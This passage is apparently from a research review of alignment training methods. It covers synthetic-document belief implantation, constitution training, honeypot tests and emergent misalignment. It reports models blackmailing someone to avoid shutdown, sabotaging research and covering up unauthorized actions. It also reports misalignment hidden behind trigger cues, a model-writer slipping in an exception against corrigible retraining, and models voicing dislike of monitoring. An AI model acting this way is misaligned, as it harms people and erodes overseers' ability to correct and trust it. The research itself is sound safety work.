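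Unlike the other safeguards, overwriting can mislead honest users. A toxicologist may act on a plausible falsehood, but would know to look elsewhere after a refusal. In the demonstration by Wang and colleagues, the model normally refused the dangerous questions, so few honest users would see the false account directly. It could still affect answers to questions the model doesn't refuse, such as how to treat ricin poisoning or what a fire investigator should look for. Wang and colleagues found no sign of this in a preliminary check, but say the problem needs more study.

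The risk grows as the method succeeds, because a model also uses a deeply implanted belief on related questions. Suppose 10,000 people ask about a toxin and ten of them mean harm. If the falsehood affects 1% of the answers to the others, it misleads about 100 honest people, ten times the number of possible attackers. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much damage an attacker could do, so the case for implanting a falsehood is much stronger for a pandemic virus than for a Molotov cocktail. Even for the virus, a developer could avoid misleading anyone by leaving the knowledge out of the model.

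## Training models on reasons and values

Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model doesn't prevent harms that need no special knowledge. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model that manages a company's email learns that someone is about to shut it down and that this person is having an affair. Any model that can write an email could blackmail that person. To prevent this, a developer has to change what the model is inclined to do, and one approach is to teach it why some actions are better than others. The developer believes these lessons are true, unlike the false claims about ovens and gravity.

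Kutasov and colleagues compared several ways of teaching models reasons and values. They measured the results with honeypots, test scenarios that give a model a tempting opportunity to misbehave. The main three offered chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took these opportunities 22% of the time on average. It had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the scenarios, so its pretraining data couldn't have included descriptions of them.

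### Examples with and without reasons

The researchers first had Claude write scenarios very similar to the honeypots. They then trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant passed up the chance to misbehave in these scenarios, but misconduct fell only to 15%.

The researchers then improved the responses by giving the assistant extra instructions while generating the transcripts, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to leave final decisions to people. They removed these instructions before training. The new responses contained more ethical reasoning. In one, the assistant could have altered performance data used in a comparison it thought unfair, but it reasoned that this would be falsification and planned to complain through the proper channels. In a transcript generated without the instructions, the assistant also refused to sabotage a rival system, but it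 wrote mostly about its own goals and the rival's poor safety record.

| Training added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens | Misconduct on the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests, with correct conduct | About 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, with correct conduct and ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million | About 1% |
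| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

In the advice transcripts, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. For instance, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network an automated defence should be able to affect without human approval. Claude declines to pick a number, explains why the decision belongs to the operations teams, the company's leaders and perhaps regulators, and suggests ways to speed up approval. Training on three million tokens of such advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of near-copies.

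The comparison isn't entirely fair to the near-copies, because the researchers prepared the advice more carefully. In the last step, Claude rewrote each answer, referring to the relevant part of its constitution. When the researchers skipped this step, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time, hardly better than with no extra training. The advice format alone therefore did little, and most of the improvement came from the content of the answers. The near-copies might have done better with the same rewriting.

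These results show that training on well-explained conduct improves conduct, but not that a model acts well because of the explanations it gives. The model's extended thinking was switched off, so the "reasoning" in these transcripts is what the assistant tells the user, which may not be how it reached its decision.

Training on the advice also led to better results on a separate automated audit that covered more kinds of misbehaviour. Training on near-copies had lowered misconduct on the honeypots without improving the audit results. Anthropic saw the same problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training on near-copies had made the honeypots a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. Its blackmail rate was close to zero, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

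### What a model falls back on

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the blackmail. Anthropic's safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, other training might have encouraged it, or the safety training might not have covered situations like these. They think this gap in coverage is largely responsible, because almost all the safety training for Claude 4 consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. They suggest that a model working as an agent may treat its instructions as the opening of a dramatic story and act as AIs do in the stories it was pretrained on, many of which are science fiction about AIs that turn on people.

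A small calculation shows why this matters for the choice of training. Suppose safety training covers 95% of the situations a model meets. The model misbehaves in 0.1% of those and in 20% of the rest, so its overall rate is

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 20% ≈ 1.1%

Halving misconduct in familiar situations lowers the total only to about 1.05%, while halving it in unfamiliar ones lowers it to about 0.6%. If the account is right, a developer should try to improve what the model relies on in unfamiliar situations.

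Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if the safety training applied mainly to the character called Claude. The researchers also trained a model on 14 million tokens of openly fictional stories in which an AI behaves as the constitution describes. Misconduct on the honeypots fell significantly, even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail or the other test scenarios. Reinforcement learning reduced misconduct even in a model without the new training, which counts against the idea that reinforcement learning had caused the problem.

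Tice and colleagues could test the influence of pretraining more directly because they pretrained their own models. They removed most discussion of AI from the training data for one model. For two others, they kept the ordinary data and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other. They then asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of short scenarios. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any training as an assistant.

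| Pretraining data | Scenarios with related synthetic documents | Scenarios without them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 45% to 9% is less impressive than it looks because the model was trained on situations close to the test. For each of those scenarios, the researchers had generated about 2,800 documents showing an AI making the right choice in a similar situation. The fall from 40% to 6% is better evidence, since no documents matched those scenarios. Adding good examples also worked much better than removing discussion of AI. One possible reason is that many of the added documents described an AI considering the harmful action and deciding against it, whereas the filtered data contained very few examples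 of such choices.

The difference persisted after every model received the same training as an assistant. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. However, the safety examples in this later training mostly concerned harmful requests from users, not deception or power-seeking by the AI, so they did little to teach the ordinary model to avoid those behaviours. A company that trained directly against them might see a smaller gap.

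One result does not fit the fallback account well. After training as an assistant, the model that had read extra documents about badly behaved AI chose the bad action less often than the one that had read ordinary text. If models simply returned to what pretraining had taught them about AI, that model should have chosen it most often. Tice and colleagues suggest that more exposure to bad behaviour may make a model easier to train out of it. Pretraining data matters, but its effect also depends on the training that follows.

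Adding the documents only during the last 1% of pretraining worked nearly as well as including them throughout, with misconduct rates of 15.2% and 13.2% respectively after training as an assistant. A developer could therefore try the method on an existing model. Average scores on seven tests of general ability fell modestly, by two to four percentage points. The method didn't protect the models from becoming broadly harmful after training on a narrow set of bad examples.

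### Documents about the constitution

Stories can improve a model's view of AIs in general, but Anthropic also wanted Claude to know its own principles. Kutasov and colleagues used SDF, the document-training method described earlier, to teach models the constitution. The most effective documents imitated ordinary web text, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, or discussed the constitution at length, as a student might in an essay. Some were neutral about the constitution or critical of it. The researchers told the model that wrote the documents not to invent facts about the constitution or the wider world.

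Researchers compared training on documents with training on chat by turning each document into a conversation in which a user asked a question and the assistant answered with a lightly rephrased version of the document. Models trained on the original documents recalled the constitution better and made up less about it than models trained on the conversations.

Kutasov and colleagues think this is because models learn most of their facts from documents in pretraining, and learn from chat mainly how to use what they know. Suppose a model trains on conversations in which the assistant explains a constitution the model has never read about. It could learn that the explanation is true, or that the assistant makes things up about this subject. Training on documents doesn't encourage the second conclusion. The difference was smaller on open-ended questions about values, which test behaviour as much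 as knowledge. The researchers acknowledge that they don't fully understand why documents work better.

A large set of these documents combined with stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Some of the stories described the thoughts of an AI showing what the researchers call good mental health, for example by setting boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation. Adding about 12,000 of these stories reduced misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. It isn't clear whether the psychological content mattered or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would have worked.

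A model could learn to recite the constitution without acting on it. To check for this, Kutasov and colleagues compared many models trained on different amounts and mixtures of documents. The models that recalled the constitution better also gave better answers to open-ended questions and blackmailed less. This is encouraging, but more training could have improved all three separately, without the model using its knowledge of the constitution to decide how to act.

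Anthropic has applied these techniques to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which never misbehaved on the agentic misalignment tests. Its training combined constitution documents, carefully written conversations and a wider range of reinforcement learning tasks. Adding tools to ordinary chat tasks also helped, even when the model didn't need them. Because Anthropic made many other improvements at the same time, the released models' good results don't show how much any one method helped.

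### The same examples, different values

More than one reason can usually explain an example of good behaviour. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026) tested whether documents could determine which reason a model learns. It trained models on synthetic documents about their spec during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning.

Researchers wrote two specs that gave different reasons for the same preferences about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. The reason was a liking for affordable things in one spec and a liking for American things in the other. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each on documents about one of the specs, then fine-tuned both on the same conversations about cheese. The copy trained on the affordability spec then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the other expressed more pro-American views on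 economic and cultural questions. Copies trained only on the documents showed the same tendencies more weakly.

This experiment is the clearest evidence that document training can change how a model interprets its later lessons. Researchers who saw only the cheese conversations couldn't have predicted which values each copy would learn. However, the values were simple and harmless, and the experiment didn't put them in conflict with a goal the model already had.

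Li and colleagues also tried the method on agentic misalignment. They wrote a spec explaining why fear of shutdown can distort judgement and why a model should distrust the idea that its ends justify harmful means. They also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage the model to accept its own replacement. Training on documents about this spec and then fine-tuning on simple conversations cut misconduct from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B, while either stage alone left it much higher.

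Fine-tuning on conversations that included written reasoning, without the documents, gave 48% and 14%. The documents therefore also offer a way to teach a model good reasoning without training directly on its chain of thought, which might help keep the chain of thought informative. But their advantage shrank as the researchers added more fine-tuning examples. In Qwen3-32B, fine-tuning with written reasoning alone eventually did about as well, and both approaches reached almost zero misconduct. Harder tests would be needed to find out whether the documents still help when a company can do a great deal of fine-tuning.

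Li and colleagues used the same method to compare rules with explanations. They started with five rules, then wrote two longer versions of similar length, one explaining the reasons for the rules and the other adding more detailed rules. Both longer versions reduced misconduct. Explanations had a clearer advantage in preventing models from reinterpreting safety rules to justify harmful acts, probably because stating a rule's purpose leaves less room to misread it. Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted the rules this way 20% of the time with the bare rules, 12% with more detailed ones and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%.

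### Where chat did more of the work

A team of interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind adapted these methods to Gemini 3 Flash, a much more capable model than those in the cheese experiment. They wrote a short list of good traits and used it to generate two kinds of training data: documents describing a Gemini that has the traits, and conversations in which the assistant shows them without mentioning the list.

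The team tested the trained models in four situations unlike the training data. In one, Gemini played a therapist whose client, played by another model, tried to get it to agree with delusions. In another, an auditing model pressed Gemini over five turns to violate a trait, changing its approach along the way. The other two tested Gemini as an agent, one under pressure to meet a target and the other facing a threat to its autonomy. Chat training improved the results on all four tests. The documents helped on most of them, often adding to the effect of the chat training. But the team spent many weeks without getting any benefit from documents, and the documents often severely damaged the model's general abilities.

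The documents were much better than chat at teaching Gemini to name the traits, for example when it was asked for three important values. But early document-trained versions that could name the traits didn't reliably show them in conversation. In Kutasov and colleagues' comparison, recall and conduct improved together, whereas here recall came first and good conduct needed further work. A developer who tested only what a model knows about its values could conclude too early that training had succeeded.

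The list itself may have been part of the difficulty. The document that worked best also explained how to weigh the traits against one another and when not to follow them. The team suspects that documents written from a bare list force each trait into situations where it doesn't belong. Its chat data had a similar problem. Each example of asking for clarification was reasonable, but there were so many that one model learned to ask for it even in reply to "What is 1+1?". The team didn't test most of its remedies separately, so its advice on documents is based more on practical experience than on experiments.

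It also found that training on the synthetic data, which contained no tool calls, could make a model worse at using tools, and that this can make safety scores misleading. In a test of harmful actions, a model that fails to act because it can't use the tools may look like one that refuses, especially if it makes up a reason for not acting. The team reduced the problem by mixing in ordinary training data.

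A model that writes training documents can change the values they are meant to teach. In *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, Lundqvist (2026) describes using Claude Opus 5.5 to write documents meant to make a model more corrigible, or willing to let people correct and retrain it, even in extreme cases. Claude added an unrequested exception allowing a model to decline to carry out a change it finds abhorrent. The trained model never consented to objectionable retraining, however many documents it was trained on, although the technique worked for the other unintuitive beliefs Lundqvist tried. This is a single anecdote, and the exception may not be the whole explanation, but developers who use models to write documents about values should check what those models add.

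### Whether the effects last

Models go through much more training after they learn about their values, so Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the benefit of document training would last. They prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of them trained on constitution documents, and then trained each version with reinforcement learning on tasks about avoiding harm. The document-trained versions kept their advantage, and their behavior continued to improve.

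Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, got a less durable result. They taught compassion for animals to two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, training one on about 3,000 documents and the other on conversations. The document-trained model scored 77% on a test of moral reasoning about animals, and the chat-trained model scored 40%. The comparison favoured the documents because they contained about 5.1 million relevant tokens, while the conversations contained 0.19 million. The documents' advantage had disappeared after fine-tuning on 5,000 unrelated examples.

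The two results are compatible. The reinforcement learning in Anthropic's experiment rewarded harmless behaviour, so it reinforced what the model had learned from the documents. The fine-tuning in the animal experiment was unrelated to compassion, and the original training was small. Values would be less likely to persist through training that rewards their opposite. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack on tasks that encourage it, and say that developers also need rewards that agree with the constitution. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. This could help developers find rewards that conflict with the intended values.

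### Beliefs, values or character

The evidence for changed beliefs is fairly good. Document-trained models know what their spec or constitution contains, and in the cheese experiment this knowledge affected what they learned next. But training can make some of these beliefs true, whereas training a model to believe that Roman concrete absorbs methane doesn't make it so. A document describing Claude as honest may be inaccurate when the model is trained on it and become accurate later, because the training helped make the model honest. If the training fails, the developer has taught the model something false about itself.

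In a model that has only been pretrained, a belief about AI is hard to separate from a disposition to act. Tice and colleagues told their models that they were AI assistants and measured which actions the models chose. Such a model chooses by predicting what an AI assistant would do, so a change in what it expects of AI assistants is also a change in how it behaves as one.

There is also some evidence that training changed the model's character, meaning a consistent way of acting that carries over to new situations. Training on advice improved conduct in tasks where the model acted alone, and training on stories about ordinary difficult conversations reduced blackmail. It is less clear how fully the model identifies with that character. Kutasov and colleagues found that after constitution training, models answered differently when asked "what do you think" and "what does Claude think". The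 gap remained in Opus 4.5 and when they added high-quality examples of Claude answering in line with its constitution. A model could know Claude's values well as facts about someone called Claude, and still not act on them when it no longer treats itself as Claude.

Showing that a model's values have changed would require more evidence. A model that values honesty should be honest when lying would help it, in situations its developers never considered, and when it is sure that nobody is testing it. The honeypots test the first condition to some extent, since the model has to accept its own replacement, but they can't establish the other two. Even a perfect score is compatible with rare failures. A model that blackmailed people in 0.3% of such situations would have about a 5% chance of completing 1,000 independent runs without blackmailing anyone. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that Anthropic's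 audits can't rule out situations in which Claude would choose to do something catastrophic.

Later experience at Anthropic supports this caution. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the company increasingly needs to look inside its models to understand misaligned behaviour, catch it as it happens and anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment. One reason is that Claude and other AI models have aimed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. By then, Anthropic had been using the newer training methods for a year, so the Claude models involved had probably been trained with them.

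These incidents are consistent with the experiments' finding that some methods generalize much better than others, but they make it unsafe to infer good values from good conduct on a few kinds of dilemma. A useful check would be to repeat the honeypots after constitution training, with the AI given a different name. If misconduct rose again, the training would have improved the model's behavior as Claude more than its behavior without that character.

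## Narrow training that changes behaviour elsewhere

When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on advice to users, it also behaved better in tasks where it acted alone. Developers welcome this, but training can also change behaviour in ways they don't want and may not test for. Belief modification carries this risk because its training data are so narrow. A developer who fine-tunes a model on 40,000 documents about one drug will test what it says about the drug and perhaps run some standard benchmarks, but has no obvious reason to ask it about politics or what century it is.

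### Insecure code and broad harm

The best-known case dates from early 2025, when Jan Betley and other researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code. In the training examples, the users hadn't asked for security holes and the assistant didn't mention them. The model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming, praising Nazis, lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice (Dubiński, Betley et al., *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). The researchers named this emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples.

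To find the cause, the researchers built two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code, but the users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither dataset seemed to produce broad misalignment. They concluded that the original examples cause misalignment because of the kind of assistant they imply. An assistant that gives flawed code to an unsuspecting user seems malicious, while one that helps a teacher doesn't.

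How often the model misbehaved depended heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original rate was 20% on eight questions the original researchers had picked afterwards for their interesting answers, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and got the same result. They also ran it on 12 open models. They gave each model 240 unfinished sentences, one of which began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them". DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship after it was trained on secure code, but about threatening the person with a gun after it was trained on insecure code. A separate model scored the completions from 0 to 10, with 10 meaning fully aligned. The table shows how much lower the average score was after training on insecure code than on secure code, in two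 training runs.

| Model | Parameters | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (could be chance) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, pretrained only | 671 billion | 1.34 (could be chance) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B, pretrained only | 30 billion | 0.34 (could be chance) | 1.00 |
| Seven others | 4 to 120 billion | No clear effect | No clear effect |

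Only two of the 12 models showed the effect in both runs, and each has more than 200 billion parameters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also reports that four large models, including Qwen3.5 with 397 billion parameters, became less aligned after training on insecure code. But in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues produced the effect in a model with only 14 billion parameters by training it on risky financial advice.

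The harm tended to appear late in training. In one DeepSeek run of 40 steps, the model had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8, when its alignment score still matched the control's. Stopping early is therefore an easy precaution. But a checkpoint counted as safe if it showed no statistically significant difference from the control, and that test can miss a small difference. It is also unknown whether an implanted belief would take hold before side effects appear, as the coding skill did.

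### Harmless data with strange effects

A careful developer would keep insecure code out of the training data, but harmless data can also change a model broadly. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which the assistant, asked to name a bird species, gave a 19th-century name that is no longer used. After three passes through these examples, the model often behaved as if it were living in the 19th century. It cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention and said that the United States had 38 states.

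Other datasets had similar effects. After training on the old German names of cities now in Poland or Czechia, a model behaved as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s. Training a model to name only Israeli dishes led it to give partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. In that model's activations, features related to Israel in general had become stronger, but features related to Israeli food had not.

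In another experiment, researchers trained the model only on good conduct, using examples that matched the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the later films. The same actor had played a murderous version of the character in the first film. When a cue in the prompt indicated the setting of the first film, the model adopted the murderous version's goals. Neither the cue nor any bad conduct appeared in the training data, so a filter for harmful examples would have found nothing to remove. The model had apparently inferred which character it was meant to be and based the rest of its behaviour on what it had learned about the films.

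Training a model on stories about well-behaved AIs relies on the same kind of inference. It is probably less risky than the earlier experiment, because the researchers there deliberately chose a character with a famous evil version. But a developer who gives a model a good character should check what else the model associates with that character, and when the character behaves badly.

### Why the broad change wins

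Betley and colleagues offer a Bayesian explanation, though they stress that explaining a result afterwards is easier than predicting it. The assistant could be described as modern, as from the 19th century, or as from the 19th century only when it names birds. If the modern assistant would give an archaic bird name one time in 100 and the other two always would, three examples of archaic names favour either of the others over the modern assistant by a factor of a million.

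The examples can't separate those two, however, because both predict them perfectly. For any training data,

P(broad | data) ÷ P(narrow | data) = [P(data | broad) ÷ P(data | narrow)] × [P(broad) ÷ P(narrow)]

The first bracket equals 1, so the outcome depends on which description was more probable before fine-tuning. Pretraining data includes plenty of text by 19th-century writers, but probably none by anyone who writes as if in the 19th century only when naming birds. If the broad description starts out 20 times as likely as the narrow one, it ends up with about 95% of their combined probability. Fine-tuning is at best a rough approximation to this calculation.

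*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) compared two solutions a model can learn from harmful training data. It can learn to misbehave only on the training subject (the narrow solution) or more generally (the broad solution). The broad solution fits the data better, holds up better when the researchers disturb it, and has more influence on how the model predicts pretraining text. In a related comparison that Betley and colleagues cite, which used malicious medical advice, the narrow solution required a larger change to the weights to fit the training data equally well.

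To obtain the narrow solution, Soligo and colleagues added a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer to some question 1% of the time and the trained model does so 20% of the time. In one common form, the divergence is

0.2 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.01) + 0.8 × ln(0.8 ÷ 0.99) ≈ 0.43

It would be zero if nothing had changed. A developer could use a similar penalty when implanting a belief, to discourage changes on other subjects. But the penalty only acts directly on the prompts the developer includes, and someone who hadn't thought that training on bird names might affect answers about history wouldn't include questions about history.

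Expert judgement may not fill that gap. Experts in a preregistered survey failed to predict emergent misalignment when asked what such training would do.

Researchers also disagree about whether all emergent misalignment has the same internal cause. Soligo and colleagues found that models trained on different harmful datasets developed the same direction in their activations. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that one model's directions for bad medical advice and bad financial advice were highly similar (0.77, where 1 means identical), but its directions for bad medical advice and insecure code had almost no similarity (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%. A monitor built to detect one form of misalignment could therefore miss another.

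The researchers propose that harmful training makes a model's answers more harmful the closer a question is to the training data in the original model's activations. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, so questions further from the training data tended to receive less harmful answers. They reported the layer that worked best and averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions, and both choices make the relationship look stronger than it would for single questions. But distance did not predict harmfulness in the models before the harmful training. It also failed to predict harm consistently when a prompt told an ordinary model to be evil, which counts against the idea that the training simply switches on an evil character.

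When the researchers changed only the format of the data, rewriting advice as code or code as advice, the misalignment rate fell by about half on average.

### Misconduct that waits for a cue

Dubiński and colleagues found that mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in the training data could hide emergent misalignment without preventing it. GPT-4o models trained on mixtures with up to 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When instructed to format its answers like code, the model trained on 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time, and the one trained on 90% did so 25.0% of the time.

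The same happened when the cue was a subject. GPT-4o was trained on recipes, 20% of them for poisonous fish dishes and the rest for ordinary dishes without fish. It then passed the standard questions, but it gave a misaligned answer 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip, and never when the user was bored on a road trip.

Adding good examples afterwards worked better. After 10,000 helpful conversations, the misalignment rate with the coding cue fell to 0.41%, still about ten times the rate without the cue.

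Dubiński and colleagues also found some misalignment in one of the original controls. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code requested for teaching passed the standard questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the prompt resembled the teaching requests. GPT-4o hardly showed this effect. The implied motive still seems to matter, since the teaching examples did much less harm.

Such a cue is hard to find by sampling ordinary questions. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 contains it, and the model misbehaves in a quarter of those. The model then misbehaves in 0.025% of all conversations, and a test of 1,000 random conversations has about a 78% chance of finding no misbehaviour (0.99975¹⁰⁰⁰). A test of 100 conversations that all contain the cue would find about 25 cases.

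One proposed remedy, inoculation prompting, adds to the bad training examples an instruction that makes the behaviour seem expected or acceptable. Dubiński and colleagues found that it reduced misalignment on ordinary questions, but that the misalignment could return when a prompt contained the instruction or, sometimes, a harmless one that resembled it. *Shallow Beliefs* tried to get the same protection by changing a belief. It trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents claiming that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find weaknesses in their tests. These documents did not protect the model from emergent misalignment when later training rewarded hacking.

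### Damage in belief-modified models

The models trained on insecure code or bird names had not undergone belief modification in the usual sense. For models trained on documents, the clearest measured side effect is that they become more likely to label invented things as real. Sutradhar and Roger summarize this with a separation score, the average probability of "real" for real things minus the average for fictional ones, so a perfect score is 1.

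| Model | Real things compared with newly invented ones | Real things compared with famous fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 0.938 | 0.992 |
| Document-trained on one false fact (average of 25 models) | 0.620 | 0.925 |
| Trained to believe any fact in a tag | 0.842 | 0.985 |

The document-trained models still mostly identified Hogwarts as fictional, but they were much worse at recognizing that an unfamiliar name, such as the "Ondari River", might refer to nothing. This fits the Bayesian explanation, because the documents describe invented findings with complete confidence, and a model can predict them well by learning that anything described confidently is real. A lesson limited to one fact would fit the documents equally well, but nothing in them favours it.

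The model trained on the tag may have kept more of the distinction because its training also included ordinary requests. In earlier trials without these requests, the false beliefs appeared far more often in conversations without a tag.

Sutradhar and Roger found no loss in either kind of model on three standard tests of knowledge, science and mathematics, so a developer who relied on these tests would have missed the damage. If a user asked about a nonexistent medicine, a damaged model could describe its side effects instead of replying that it doesn't recognise the name.

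Another shift looked like an improvement. Before training, Qwen3.6-27B used blackmail in 121 of 240 runs of a test scenario. After it was trained to believe facts in a tag, and then trained with reinforcement learning, it did so in 33. The training wasn't meant to make the model more ethical, and the result doesn't show that it did. The model may have become less inclined to take any complicated action. Such a large change in a behaviour the training didn't target is a reason to investigate, even when the change is in the right direction.

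Document training can also reduce general ability. Apollo Research did not routinely measure this, but when it later ran two benchmarks on some of its document-trained models, one on following instructions and one on knowledge, it found lower scores. Between 2% and 10% of outputs from gpt-oss-120b also began normally, then trailed off into random text or something like a web page. Kimi K2.5 had almost no such failures. Apollo suspected that the documents were causing models to lose the ability to end a reply, but adding the usual end marker to the documents didn't fix the problem.

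Apollo's results don't conflict with those of Sutradhar and Roger, because the models and training methods differed. Apollo left ordinary web text out of some of its training and often trained on the same documents several times. The order of training may also matter. A researcher on another team told Apollo that a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 model kept its abilities when it trained on the documents before learning to be an assistant.

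### Opinions, facts and beliefs about the model itself

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, compared how far the effects of training on opinions and on facts spread. The researchers trained some models on conversations expressing liberal or conservative views. The effect was weaker on questions further from politics, but it still influenced the models' results on a separate task that measured gender bias. They trained other models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and unnecessary medical diagnoses. This changed the models' attitudes on directly related questions, but not on loosely related ones or in practical tasks.

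This suggests that implanting facts through documents is less likely to shift a model's wider behaviour than training it to express views. But developers usually want an implanted fact to affect practical tasks, so the result also suggests that the method may not work well enough. Slocum and colleagues found that implanted facts often did affect practical tasks, but training that achieves this might also have more unwanted effects on other behaviour. The comparison also changed content and format together. Format alone can halve emergent misalignment, so training on conversations about factory farming might have affected wider behaviour more than training on the documents did.

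Beliefs about the model itself seem more likely to affect its other behaviour. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) describes an experiment in which Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models on text containing claims of consciousness. The models began to express sadness about being shut down, dislike of having their reasoning monitored, and a wish for autonomy and lasting memory. None of these preferences appeared in the training text. The effect was strongest in GPT-4.1 and weaker in two open models. The models still cooperated in practical tasks.

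That experiment is the closest of these to belief modification for safety. Suppose a developer trains a model to believe that its makers watch it closely. Even if the developer means well, the model might become more careful, or it might infer that its makers distrust it and adopt whatever attitudes it associates with being distrusted.

The insecure-code results are weaker evidence that training on ordinary facts is dangerous, because an article about Roman concrete doesn't show an assistant harming its user and looks nothing like a conversation. Treating the 20% rate as a forecast for such training would be misleading. The bird-name results are more relevant, because they show that harmless data can still imply something much broader. Studies that implanted neutral facts have so far measured damage mostly to knowledge and fluency rather than to morals, but few have looked for moral changes.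 In experiments by Wang and colleagues, false accounts of dangerous subjects slightly weakened refusals.

### Checks for shifts nobody planned

A good comparison starts with a matched control, which is a second copy of the model trained on true documents of the same length, style and number. A shift that appears only in the copy trained on false documents is then probably due to the falsehood, while a shift in both copies is due to document training in general. A difference in length can produce a misleading result. Rao and colleagues first found that about 40 good examples realigned a misaligned model and made it resist further bad training, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. The resistance disappeared once the researchers matched the lengths.

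The tests also need to cover many kinds of behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark with 3,202 items on eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and making things up. It compares each model before and after fine-tuning, leaves out questions on the training subject, and tracks incoherent answers and lost abilities separately. Across eight models and 13 datasets, models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways, so an average score can hide a large shift in a single behaviour.

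Testing whether a model refuses harmful requests can't replace checking how it answers harmless ones. Rao and colleagues ran a standard jailbreak benchmark on their misaligned models and found no strong sign of misalignment, because the models treated harmful questions much as before, even though they gave harmful answers to harmless questions.

Even a broad benchmark covers only the behaviours on its list, and this one would not include a question about how many states the US has. To find unlisted shifts, a developer could ask the model thousands of ordinary questions before and after training, and have people or another model describe the differences without knowing what the training was about. It would be sensible to add questions about the date, the model's identity, politics and invented things, since answers on all of these have shifted in experiments. Comparing activations before and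 after training, as Minder and colleagues did, can also reveal that the subject of the training has become prominent in the model's activations even when it reads unrelated text.

The developer should then repeat the questions with cues from the training data, such as its subject, format and typical phrases. Measuring distance in the original model's activations can help the developer choose which questions to try first. Small changes in wording are also worth testing, because Li, Dai and colleagues found that adding a few random tokens to the end of a question could change the average harmfulness of the answers by more than 50 points on a 100-point scale.

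Developers have to run these checks on the copy they will release, because two runs of the same recipe can differ, as the table of open models shows. A model that passes may still change later. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) found that training which altered a model's default character made the effects of later narrow training spread more widely, even when the two stages targeted different behaviours. A developer who implants a belief and then continues training should repeat the checks after the last stage.
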